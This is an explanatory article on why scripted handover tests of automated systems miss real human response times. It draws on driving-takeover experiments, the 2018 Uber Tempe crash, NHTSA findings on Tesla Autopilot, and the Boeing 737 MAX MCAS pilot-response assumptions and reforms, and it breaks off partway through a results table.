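# Testing automated systems with real human operators: what scripted handover tests miss

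## What does a scripted handover test check, and what does it leave out?

In a *handover*, an automated system passes control or a decision to a person. Autopilots return control of aircraft to pilots, operators in nuclear control rooms step in when automatic control reaches its limits, and some AI systems refer doubtful cases to a human reviewer. Handovers let engineers use a system before it can handle every situation, because a person handles the rest. Safety then depends on what that person can do at the moment the system stops.

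In *Automation Aftereffects*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022) studied 17 drivers on a Swedish test track in a car with a simulated autopilot for traffic jams. The car seemed to drive itself, but a second driver was steering from the back seat. The autopilot worked only below 70 km/h and behind another car. While it was on, the drivers played a game on a tablet. When the car ahead sped up, they heard a tone, felt the seat belt tighten and saw a message that the autopilot was ending, with a red bar that shrank over six seconds. To take control, they had to press two buttons on the steering wheel for 0.6 seconds. If they had not done so by the time the bar ran out, a message about a safe stop appeared on the display. A few seconds after the tone, the car ahead changed lane and revealed a zone of traffic cones, which the drivers had to steer through themselves.

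The tone, the belt and the message form the *takeover request*, the signal by which a system asks a person to take control. *Takeover time* runs from the request to the person's first deliberate control input, although Pipkorn and colleagues measure to a slightly later point, when the automation switches off. The *time budget* runs from the request to the last moment at which the person's action can still prevent harm. It may differ from the six seconds on the display, since the first cone was 9 to 11 seconds ahead when the request came. *Takeover quality* is how well the person controls the situation after responding, which here means how cleanly the driver gets through the cones. A driver absorbed in the game is *out of the loop*, meaning they have not been controlling or following the process and must first rebuild an understanding of it. The safe stop is a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, an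 automatic action that lowers risk when nobody takes over.

For cars, the usual scale of automation comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver supervises it constantly. At Level 3 (*conditional automation*), the system does all the driving under set conditions, and the driver may look away but must respond to a takeover request. A Level 4 system can bring the car to a safe stop by itself, so nobody has to respond. A Level 3 system is supposed to give the driver "sufficient time" to respond appropriately, but the document doesn't specify how many seconds that is. This is reasonable for a taxonomy, which imposes no requirements, but it means someone else has to determine the number.

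### A test that ends in a pass

A *scripted handover test* triggers a handover in a known scenario and checks the system's output, while the testers assume, simulate or rehearse the human response. Suppose an engineer writes one for the traffic-jam function. The script feeds the car's computer sensor data in which the car ahead accelerates away. The software detects that its operating conditions no longer hold. The tone sounds, the belt tightens and the message appears, and the script checks that all of this happens within, say, a fifth of a second. Three seconds later, the script sends a signal that simulates the driver pressing the two buttons. The automation releases the steering and the pedals, and the display changes to manual mode. In another run, the script sends no button signal and checks that the safe stop begins after six seconds. The log shows every event in the right order and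 within its tolerance, so the test passes.

The three-second figure is a problem because it came from the engineer who wrote the script, yet in the log it looks just like the measured times beside it. The car would also have passed if the engineer had entered one second or five.

Putting a test driver in the seat helps less if the driver knows that the tone is coming and has pressed the buttons forty times that week. Such a test lacks a *naive operator*, a participant who does not know which event will occur and did not help to develop the system. Naivety is a matter of degree. Pipkorn and colleagues recruited Volvo Cars employees but excluded anyone who worked on automated driving or drove test cars for a living. Their drivers had still practised the buttons and encountered the cones before the first handover that counted.

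Engineers still have good reasons to run scripted tests. The tests are easy to repeat and create the same conditions each time. They can cover thousands of combinations of speed, weather and sensor fault overnight, far more than volunteers could sit through, and rerunning them after a software change shows whether something that used to work has broken. They also catch the most basic failure, an alert that never fires. An operator can't respond to a missing alert, so a system that fails this check is not ready for a trial with people.

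Systems engineers call this kind of check *verification*, which establishes that the system does what its specification says. They distinguish it from *validation*, which establishes that the specified system serves its purpose. In its systems engineering handbook, NASA describes verification tests as the official record that a system meets its requirements, and notes that engineers, technicians or other test personnel generally run them in a controlled environment. Validation tests use realistic or simulated conditions to judge whether the product is effective and suitable for typical users. Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011), in slides for a systems engineering symposium, apply the same distinction to requirements, noting that a requirement may be correct and complete in form but not represent what the customer needs.

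That last possibility is the dangerous one for handovers. The requirement "The takeover request shall sound six seconds before release" is good for testers because it is short and precise, and a machine can check it. Whether six seconds is enough, though, depends on the driver. Ten thousand runs of the script would give excellent evidence that the car provides the six seconds, but no evidence that a driver can take over in that time. Testing that requires a *human-in-the-loop trial*, in which real people operate the system and researchers measure their responses.

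### When a handover can work

A handover is useful only if the person notices the request, understands the situation, chooses the right action, has the means to carry it out, and acts early enough for the action to take effect. A driver may mistake the tone for a telephone, or may understand exactly what is wrong but reach for a control that no longer responds. In aviation, the Boeing 737 MAX became the best-known case of a design that relied on pilots understanding the situation without ensuring that they would.

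The time condition can be written as an inequality:

*N* + *U* + *C* + *A* ≤ *H* − *L*

The left side contains the times that the person needs to notice the request (*N*), understand the situation (*U*), choose an action (*C*) and carry it out at the controls (*A*). On the right, *H* is the time from the request to the harm if nobody acts, and *L* is how long before the moment of harm the action must begin in order to prevent it. Brakes, for instance, need distance to slow a car. The whole right side is the time budget, and the *time margin* is this budget minus the left side. A negative margin makes an *infeasible handover*, one that the intended operators cannot bring to a safe outcome. Lack of information, skill or means of control can also make a handover infeasible, however much time there is.

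The sum is a simplification because these stages overlap: a driver can move a foot to the brake while still working out what the tone meant. For the same reason, a takeover time is a poor measure of the left-hand side. Wintersberger, Green and Riener, in *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?*, distinguish "sufficient" control, which a driver has as soon as they are physically able to drive, from "full" control, which requires a complete grasp of the situation. They point out that most studies measure only up to the physical reaction, and few include the time people need to regain awareness of their surroundings. They also object to reporting a minimum or a mean, because takeover times vary a great deal and a time budget just long enough for the average driver will be too short for a large share of the others.

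Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gave an early statement of the argument that designers tend to underestimate what the operator needs. The paper is about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, which means long periods of watching and occasional emergencies. Manual skill fades without use, so a formerly expert operator who takes over may set the process oscillating, and then find it hard to tell whether the odd readings come from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Operators also need time to learn the current state of the plant. Bainbridge reports that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must take over quickly from automatic control doesn't have that time and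 acts on minimal information. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the job also requires more skill than normal running.

Bainbridge concluded that manual shutdown is usable if the process can keep running for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. For somewhat faster failures, frequent practice on a realistic simulator can give operators well-learned responses that save time. A failure that unfolds within a few seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she advised against building the process.

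### An alert 0.2 seconds before impact

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An experimental driving system was controlling the car, a modified Volvo XC90, and one operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and intervene. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

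| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification switches among vehicle, bicycle and unknown object; each change discards the record of her movement |
| 1.2 | The system recognises an emergency and suppresses its own braking for one second, with no alert |
| 0.2 | The suppression ends, an alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
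| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer, at 39 mph |

Uber had added the one-second suppression because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second, the system was meant to check the hazard or the operator was meant to take control. When the second ended, the car could have avoided the collision only by braking harder than the system's limit, and the design ruled out emergency braking just to soften an impact. So the car sounded its alert and began to plan a gentle deceleration. All of this followed the design, so the car would have passed a scripted test that presented an unavoidable collision and checked for one second of suppression, then an alert, then a slowdown.

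The time budget, however, was negative. NTSB calculates that the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph under maximum braking. At the same deceleration, it would have stopped in about 21 metres. It would have covered that distance in 1.1 seconds at constant speed, so the lead *L* is about 1.1 seconds rather than 2.1. With *H* at 0.2 seconds, the alert came about 0.9 seconds too late for even instant, full braking to stop the car short of the pedestrian. If the alert had sounded when the system first recognised the emergency, the operator would have had about a tenth of a second to respond.

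The alert could not have helped any operator, but it was not the only reason for the crash. Uber's procedures required the operator to spot hazards unprompted. That could have worked with an attentive operator, who the NTSB found would have had 2 to 4 seconds to detect the pedestrian and begin to respond. This operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds before the impact until about one second before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate handling of operator complacency as a contributing cause.

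Earlier in the same trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted the same operator that it was disengaging, and she took manual control three seconds later. In that handover, the alert was audible, the controls worked and the operator responded. But the later alert gave her only 0.2 seconds, a fifteenth of the time she had taken to respond to the first.

A script could have exposed a fault this large without volunteers by comparing the time of the alert with the time of the impact, provided that someone had first written down how long a person takes to respond. The Volvo's factory-fitted automatic braking offered an alternative to relying on the operator, but it and the factory collision warning switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors and no response from the driver. Automatic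 braking started 1.4 seconds before the projected impact. It avoided the collision in 17 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

### Control released in the last second

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it throughout and cannot count on a takeover request. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating it after a series of crashes into stationary emergency vehicles. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) analyses 16 such crashes, some into road maintenance vehicles, and finds that Autopilot on average gave up control less than one second before the first impact. A log of such a crash would record a completed transfer to the driver, but at motorway speed a driver who had been relying on the system until then could have done almost nothing in the time left.

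The figure is an average, so the interval may have differed in individual crashes, and it does not show that the release caused the collisions. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene ahead for an average of 8 seconds. NHTSA found that in the eleven crashes with detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, although all had their hands on the wheel. Nine of the eleven cars gave no warning about driver engagement until the last minute before the crash, and four of those nine gave none at all during the final period of Autopilot use.

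NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), a larger analysis published two years later, covers 109 frontal crashes for which investigators could determine how long the hazard had been visible. It had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, for two to five seconds in 42, and for less than two seconds in 8. Among 135 incidents with usable data on the driver's response, the driver braked in the last second or not at all in 82 per cent. The data include only crashes, so they omit drivers who intervened in time and can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Before Tesla's recall of December 2023, the drivers in these crashes had met the company's criteria for driver engagement, but NHTSA concluded that they were not sufficiently engaged in driving. A machine can register a hand on the wheel, or the simulated button press in a script, whether or not the person has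 understood anything.

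## Why did simulator tests of the Boeing 737 MAX miss how airline pilots would respond?

Boeing tested how pilots responded when part of the 737 MAX's tail moved without their command. It ran these tests in an engineering flight simulator and used the pilots' responses to help decide how dangerous the failure was. In October 2018 and March 2019, airline crews faced the same failure on real flights, and two aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board. The simulator had reproduced the tail's movement, but not the sensor fault that caused it or the alarms that came with that fault.

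### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose up when the aircraft flies at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls. To counter the engines' effect, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS worked only in manual flight with the wing flaps retracted. It read the angle from only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it in normal flight.

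Pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. If the sensor still showed a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later. To end the cycle, the crew had to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches and trim the aircraft by hand. These steps are part of the standard procedure for a *runaway stabiliser*, a failure in which the motor drives the stabiliser without a command.

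When MCAS misfired, the pilots had to take over from it, but they received no takeover request. Boeing had rejected the idea of an MCAS indicator light, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Most pilots did not know that MCAS existed. In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a version that also worked at low speeds and could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. A few hours later, Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual, and the FAA agreed.

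### A failure without its cause

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing tested the hazard. Engineers made the simulated stabiliser move as fast and for as long as MCAS would have moved it. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and they felt the control column grow heavier. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to know how pilots would respond to the movement, whatever its cause.

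Several different faults might move the stabiliser, and one test could stand for all of them only if they had no other effect on the pilots. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor has many other effects. It sets off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall. It also corrupts the airspeed and altitude readings on one side of the cockpit, which brings up the warnings IAS DISAGREE and ALT DISAGREE. None of this happened in the simulator. The test pilots had one problem to identify, whereas an airline crew would have to find it among several and decide which checklist came first. Boeing therefore measured the response when *U*, the time condition's term for the time needed to understand the situation, was close to its minimum.

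Some of Boeing's engineers had thought about the alarms missing from the simulator tests. In June 2016, a group met to discuss repeated MCAS activation and asked what a false high reading from the sensor would do. The minutes, which the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained, show that they expected other systems, such as the stick shaker, to react as well, and concluded that MCAS was small in comparison and needed no redesign. So they took the alarms as a reason to worry less about MCAS, without asking whether a pilot could still recognise an MCAS failure while the alarms were going off.

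### Four assumptions and a rating

The NTSB lists four assumptions about pilots that Boeing used in the simulator assessment:

1. Pilots readily recognise an uncommanded input from a system and can counter it by moving the flight controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
2. Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
3. The pilot acts immediately to reduce any increased force on the controls, by re-trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
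4. Trained crews follow the procedures they have memorised for the failure.

Boeing used simulator tests to rate the hazard of an uncommanded MCAS movement. Aircraft manufacturers rate failures as "minor", "major", "hazardous" or "catastrophic", and the rating determines how much protection the design must have. For normal flight, Boeing rated the movement "major", meaning that it would be rare and might reduce the crew's control of the aircraft or add to their workload. In a 2019 presentation to the NTSB, Boeing explained that it expected pilots to notice the movement from the trim wheel, the flight path or the column forces. They could then return to level flight with the column alone or with the trim. If the movement was continuous, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure for it.

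Every step in this argument depends on the pilots' response. Without it, the same movement can end in a dive, which is more severe than a "major" hazard. A "major" hazard was not serious enough to require redundancy, such as a second sensor feeding MCAS. Boeing thus used an expected pilot response to justify a design in which that response was the main protection against the failure of a single part. After the redesign of March 2016, pilots repeated the assessment in a motion simulator, and Boeing kept the same rating.

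### Three flights

The fault first appeared on 28 October 2018, on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's stick shaker started as the aircraft lifted off and continued for the whole flight. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began to push the nose down, and the crew countered it with the trim switches several times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain turned off the trim motor with the cutout switches, then turned it back on, and the problem returned almost at once. He turned the motor off again, and the crew flew the rest of the way with manual trim. They worked through the checklists for unreliable airspeed, altitude disagreement and a runaway stabiliser.

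The next day, a different crew took off in the same aircraft with the same fault. MCAS moved the stabiliser for ten seconds, the crew trimmed it back, and five seconds later MCAS moved it again. The crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from operating, and then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS activated more than 20 times. The crew countered each activation until the last few, which they only partly offset. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. The NTSB's account of the flight does not mention the crew using the cutout switches.

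On 10 March 2019, the reading from the left angle-of-attack sensor of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off. MCAS moved the stabiliser for nine seconds, and the captain first used the trim switches roughly 12 seconds after the movement began. After a second activation, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. But the aircraft was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. Two short electric trim inputs about half a minute before impact suggest that they had turned the trim motor back on. MCAS activated again five seconds later, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

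Some of Boeing's assumptions held part of the time. The second Lion Air crew re-trimmed repeatedly, much as the third assumption predicts. But re-trimming only postponed the next activation, and none of the three crews went straight to the runaway-stabiliser procedure when the first movement began. One reason may be that MCAS didn't behave like a continuous runaway, because it moved the stabiliser intermittently and stopped whenever the pilots trimmed. The assumption about strength also looks doubtful. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that two activations without a correction made the column too heavy to move.

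The NTSB concluded that in all three flights, including the one that landed safely, the pilots' responses differed from one another and did not match what Boeing had assumed. It based its accounts of the flights on preliminary accident reports. Three flights are too few to estimate what share of crews would have coped, or to separate the effect of the alarms from that of training or of not knowing about MCAS. But information alone was evidently not enough. Four months before the Ethiopian accident, the FAA had described the symptoms of the fault in an emergency directive and told pilots to leave the switches in the cutout position.

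The first Lion Air crew survived the failure, so at least some pilots could manage the handover. Their success was not enough to support Boeing's rating, which relied on ordinary crews responding correctly and quickly every time.

### How an instruction to wait became a prediction

A test pilot checking how an aircraft behaves after a failure knows the failure is coming and could correct it at once. Under FAA guidance, test pilots therefore wait before they begin to recover the aircraft. They allow a *recognition time*, often one second, for an airline pilot to realise that something is wrong, and then a *reaction time*. *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (General Aviation Manufacturers Association, 2023) gives the reaction time as one to three seconds, depending on the phase of flight, so with a one-second recognition time the total wait is at most four seconds.

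After the second crash, the FAA asked a team from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The team, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, observed in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that manufacturers seemed to have turned the instruction to wait four seconds into a design assumption that an airline pilot will respond correctly within four seconds of a malfunction. But the wait is set in advance, like the simulated button press in the traffic-jam script, so the test doesn't measure how quickly airline pilots respond.

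For MCAS, the assumption led to a simple calculation. The stabiliser moved at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move

0.27 × 4 ≈ 1.1 degrees,

which a pilot should have been able to overcome. A single activation could continue to 2.5 degrees, however, and at the same rate that takes a little over nine seconds. The first movements on the two accident flights lasted ten and nine seconds. The Ethiopian captain, who first trimmed after about 12 seconds, therefore had to undo more than twice the movement in the calculation.

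The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the one-second and three-second figures. The three-second figure dates back at least to guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Manufacturers had to justify a recognition time only if they assumed less than one second, so they could use the standard figure without justification even for a confusing failure that might take much longer to recognise. In FAA studies that the review did find, general aviation pilots took many seconds, and sometimes many minutes, to recognise and respond to malfunctions. The review also found a NASA study in which working airline pilots took much longer than the guidance assumed, even for events they expected.

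The team also distinguished test pilots, who know which fault is coming and what to do about it, from airline pilots, who expect no fault on a routine flight. *Managing the Unexpected* (Werfelman, 2023) describes a small study in which airline pilots took nearly twice as long as test pilots to react to signs of unreliable airspeed. Making a test pilot wait four seconds imitates the delay but not the confusion, because the test pilot still knows what to do when the wait is over.

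### The pilot who took more than ten seconds

A Boeing simulator session had shown years earlier that a pilot could be slow to respond to a runaway stabiliser. On 1 November 2012, a Boeing engineer emailed colleagues about recent trials of this failure during a wind-up turn, a manoeuvre in which the pilot steadily tightens the turn. One pilot, with help from the other crew member, recognised the failure and reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds to reach for the cutout switch and found the condition "catastrophic".

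The engineer asked whether training and knowledge of MCAS would make pilots react quickly enough to justify a "hazardous" rating, or whether Boeing should assume that some pilots would be too slow and rate the failure "catastrophic". Boeing rated it "hazardous" in these tight turns and "major" in normal flight. Six internal documents from 2015 to 2018 give four seconds as the typical reaction time and make the "hazardous" rating conditional on pilots having training to recognise the runaway and working as a team. According to the same documents, a reaction slower than ten seconds would be catastrophic, because the crew could not stop the aircraft from gaining too much speed.

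The email gives little support for calling four seconds typical, since it describes two pilots and one of them needed more than twice that long. After this result, Boeing should have tested more pilots, preferably airline pilots, or designed for the slower response. Instead, it relied on training and knowledge of the system, and later removed MCAS from the manual.

The trials used the earlier version of MCAS in an unusual manoeuvre, so they don't predict exactly what happened in 2018. They did show that a professional pilot in a simulator could take much longer to respond than assumed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA or its airline customers about the result. Michael Teal, the programme's chief project engineer, said that he learned of it only while preparing for his interview with the committee's staff in 2020. He added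 that he had always known a runaway stabiliser would be catastrophic if pilots did not intervene. However, the test had shown that a pilot could intervene too late.

### The case for Boeing and the FAA

Boeing used the same four assumptions for all its aircraft, and the NTSB found them consistent with federal regulations and the FAA's flight-test guide. The guide included the explicit assumption that a pilot would act immediately to relieve heavy control forces after a failure. In November 2018, a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that MCAS and a trained pilot were parts of one system and that the FAA certified them together. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, defended the design in similar terms, saying that the runaway-stabiliser procedure was well known and had worked for the first Lion Air crew.

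Official reviews support part of this defence. In an unfinished review after the Lion Air crash, the FAA found gaps in what Boeing had told it about MCAS but no breach of its regulations. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that an expert committee, appointed by the US transportation secretary in April 2019, judged the certification process effective overall but recommended broader safety assessments. If Boeing never told the FAA about the ten-second result, the FAA could hardly have acted on it.

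FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond correctly, partly on the condition that they showed their controls and warnings would minimize crew errors. The NTSB objected that Boeing had not examined all the alarms that could accompany an MCAS failure, so it had not properly tested whether it met that condition. The NTSB also blamed the FAA for giving manufacturers no clear direction on combinations of alarms. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had never singled out MCAS for extra human-factors scrutiny, and that disconnected groups within the FAA had received information about it in fragments. The review's chairman warned in the covering letter that a complex system may comply with every regulation and still be unsafe.

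The FAA kept relying on an assumed pilot response after the first crash. In December 2018, its analysts estimated the risk of flying the 737 MAX with MCAS unchanged. They assumed that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly, and still predicted more than 15 fatal crashes over the 30-year life of the fleet. The predicted number rises in proportion to the share of pilots who fail, so one failure in ten would have meant more than 150 crashes. By then, two Lion Air crews had met the fault and one of them had crashed. Two crews are too few to estimate a rate, but their experience gave little reason for confidence in one in 100. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing prepared a software correction, which the agency expected by July 2019, but the Ethiopian aircraft crashed in March.

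### What has changed since

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide for 20 months. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, a Congressional Research Service report, traces the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which the US Congress passed in December 2020, to the two crashes. Under the Act's provision on response times, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Pilot training requirements*, the manufacturer of a new or modified airliner must show before the FAA certifies it that the design accounts for realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond when something goes wrong. The manufacturer must base those assumptions on test data, analysis or another technical method of validation, and take account of scientific consensus among human-factors experts. Since analysis can suffice, a manufacturer might meet the requirement without running a new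 trial with pilots.

The law also directs the FAA to write rules for late changes such as the 2016 redesign of MCAS. A manufacturer that modifies an existing airliner would have to assess how each significant change affects the whole aircraft, using realistic pilot response times, and update the assessment when the design changes again. Since 27 December 2022, the law has also required newly certified airliners to have an alerting system that helps the crew decide what to do first when alarms compete, unless the manufacturer applied for certification before 27 December 2020.

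The FAA has also revised its general approach to safety assessment. The guidance in force when Boeing designed MCAS dated from 1988, and an advisory group had proposed replacing it in 2001. The Joint Authorities Technical Review called the 1988 guidance "geriatric" and urged the FAA to update it quickly. In December 2022, the FAA published a proposed rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2022), with draft guidance, and it adopted both in August 2024. EASA, Europe's aviation regulator, issued a memorandum in 2022 on human factors in hazard assessments. FlightGlobal quotes EASA as acknowledging that crews may not behave as manufacturers assumed during certification.

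GAMA noted in 2023 that manufacturers had no official guidance on validating the assumptions about crews in hazard assessments. It recommended that the industry develop methods for recording and testing those assumptions, demonstrating realistic response times and choosing representative pilots. Manufacturers could still start from a standard response time, but they would have to validate it for the particular failure, including the surprise and alarms that come with it. GAMA has since published *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), an optional method for identifying likely crew errors, and *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025). Manufacturers still need a separate method for demonstrating realistic response times.

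The legal duty to use realistic response times takes effect only on the day after the FAA issues regulations based on an expert review of its assumptions about pilots. Congress told the FAA to begin that review within 30 days but set no deadline for finishing it. The U.S. Code text published in April 2026 still makes the duty depend on those regulations and gives no fixed starting date. Congress also let the FAA decide which of the review's recommendations require regulation. If the agency decides none do, the law provides no other way for the duty to begin.

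## How long do people take to resume control?

Researchers have timed drivers in more than a hundred takeover experiments, and the average takeover time is a little under three seconds. That average would be better than a guess for the traffic-jam script, but measured takeover times depend on when the researchers stopped the clock, what the drivers were doing beforehand and, especially, how much time the experiment allowed them.

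### Where the clock stops

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO 21959) defines takeover time as the interval from the takeover request to the start of manual driving. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on takeovers and found that researchers interpret "the start of manual driving" in two ways. Some measure until the driver is physically ready, for instance when the driver puts their hands back on the wheel or presses the button that ends the automation. Others measure until the driver first deliberately steers or brakes.

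The measured time can more than double if measurement ends when the driver regains control of the car rather than when the driver presses the button. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* (2022) reports the two stages separately for 540 takeovers. Drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to react and press the button, then another 3.89 seconds to regain control, for a total of about seven seconds. The stages differed more in range than in average length. The first never exceeded 5.55 seconds, while the second ranged from almost nothing to 21.2 seconds.

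Physical readiness is also a poor measure of how hard a handover is. Liang and colleagues cite two experiments in which drivers took about the same time to get physically ready in different scenarios, perhaps because reaching for the wheel is close to a reflex. A tester who recorded only when drivers put their hands on the wheel could make the traffic situation much harder and see no change in the result.

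Researchers who measure the time to a driver's first deliberate input need a rule for what counts as deliberate, since a driver who grabs the wheel will move it slightly without meaning to. Many use a steering angle of 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed 10 per cent of the way down. Smaller movements only steady the car or barely slow it. Others use a threshold for steering acceleration, so two laboratories may time the same movement differently.

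Researchers also leave drivers who never respond out of the mean takeover time, because those drivers have no time to record. The mean therefore makes drivers seem quicker to resume control than they are.

### Urgent handovers

The 2-degree and 10-per-cent thresholds come from an experiment by Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), reported in *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* They put 32 BMW employees in a motion simulator, where the car drove itself at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway while the drivers did a visual task on a tablet. The researchers had told them that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it signalled for help. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved aside and revealed an accident in their lane, just as a tone sounded and an icon appeared to signal that they should take over. Half of the drivers were five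 seconds from the accident at that point, and the other half were seven. Each driver met the accident only once, so nobody could learn from an earlier attempt.

| | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers analysed | 15 | 13 |
| Mean time to first deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| Mean time to first deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Mean takeover time (whichever came first) | 2.10 s | 2.89 s |
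| Mean time left before the accident | 2.90 s | 4.11 s |

Drivers who had two extra seconds to take over began using the controls about 0.8 seconds later, which still left them about 1.2 seconds more for the manoeuvre.

Another 17 people drove the same route by hand, without a tone, and Gold and colleagues analysed 13 of them. In the five-second condition, these drivers responded 1.23 seconds after the vehicle ahead swerved, excluding one person who changed lane before there was anything to see. The difference of about 0.9 seconds estimates how much longer drivers take to respond when the car has been driving itself, including the time to get their hands back to the wheel. The estimate is rough because only four drivers remained in the manual group.

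Small differences in takeover time matter to manufacturers because the car has to detect a problem before it can alert the driver. At 120 km/h, a car covers 167 metres in five seconds and 233 metres in seven, so giving the driver two more seconds means the sensors must detect the problem about 67 metres further away.

Researchers at Stanford University gave drivers two, five or eight seconds to respond to a hazard. In their first experiment, 27 drivers sat in a simulated car that drove itself at 45 mph towards a bend where construction equipment blocked one lane. The car announced "Emergency, automation off" and released the controls immediately. Every driver with five or eight seconds got round the bend in the open lane. Of the nine who had two seconds, one left the road, one crossed into the oncoming lanes and one hit an excavator. These drivers had no other task, and most had been watching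 the road. *Emergency, Automation Off* (Mok, Johns and colleagues, 2015) reports a second experiment, with 30 distracted drivers. According to Liang and colleagues, the researchers tested the same three time limits and suggested five seconds.

Neither experiment gives a takeover time. The first measured whether drivers got through the bend, which is closer to what a manufacturer needs to know. It provides good evidence that two seconds is too short, since a third of a fairly attentive group failed. Its evidence that five seconds is enough is weaker, because even if one driver in ten failed when given five seconds, a group of nine would have no failures about 39 per cent of the time.

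### Handovers without a hurry

Many handovers on real roads would involve no emergency. For example, a car may reach the end of the motorway section on which it can drive itself, which is predictable well in advance. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) studied 26 drivers in non-emergency handovers. The drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the system, and resumed control when it prompted them. The simulated car was travelling at 70 mph in normal motorway conditions, according to a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society in Claims Journal, and there was nothing ahead to avoid.

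In Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. At 70 mph, a car travels about 60 metres in the shortest of those times and about 800 in the longest. Eriksson and Stanton had reviewed 25 earlier experiments, most of which involved urgent takeovers, and the mean time was 2.96 seconds. Their own drivers took much longer than those experiments suggested. Drivers who had been reading were slower, and their times varied more, than drivers who had been monitoring.

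The summary describes the range as the time that drivers "needed", but the experiment cannot establish that because nobody was in danger or in a hurry. A driver could finish reading a paragraph and look around before touching the wheel. The slowest driver might have taken over in five seconds if a lorry had been blocking the road. The experiment is better evidence of how people behave when a car makes a routine request. For that purpose, the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) sensibly advises designers to consider the whole range of times as well as the average.

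### What slows drivers down and what speeds them up

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. Most of the studies compared several conditions, so the analysis covered 520 mean takeover times. These means averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from a study in which the request was a 60-second countdown. The analysis also included Level 2 systems, button presses as well as steering and braking, and some experiments without a request, which measured takeover time from when the hazard appeared.

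They looked for the causes of this variation in several ways. They compared pairs of conditions from the same study that differed in a single respect, such as holding a phone or having no phone. They also fitted a statistical model to all 520 means to estimate the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. The model uses the logarithm of takeover time, so the factors' effects on that time multiply.

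| Change in conditions | Average difference between paired conditions | Multiplier in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Longer budget (pairs) or low instead of high urgency (model) | +1.35 s | × 1.60 |
| Device held in the hand | +1.33 s | × 1.26 |
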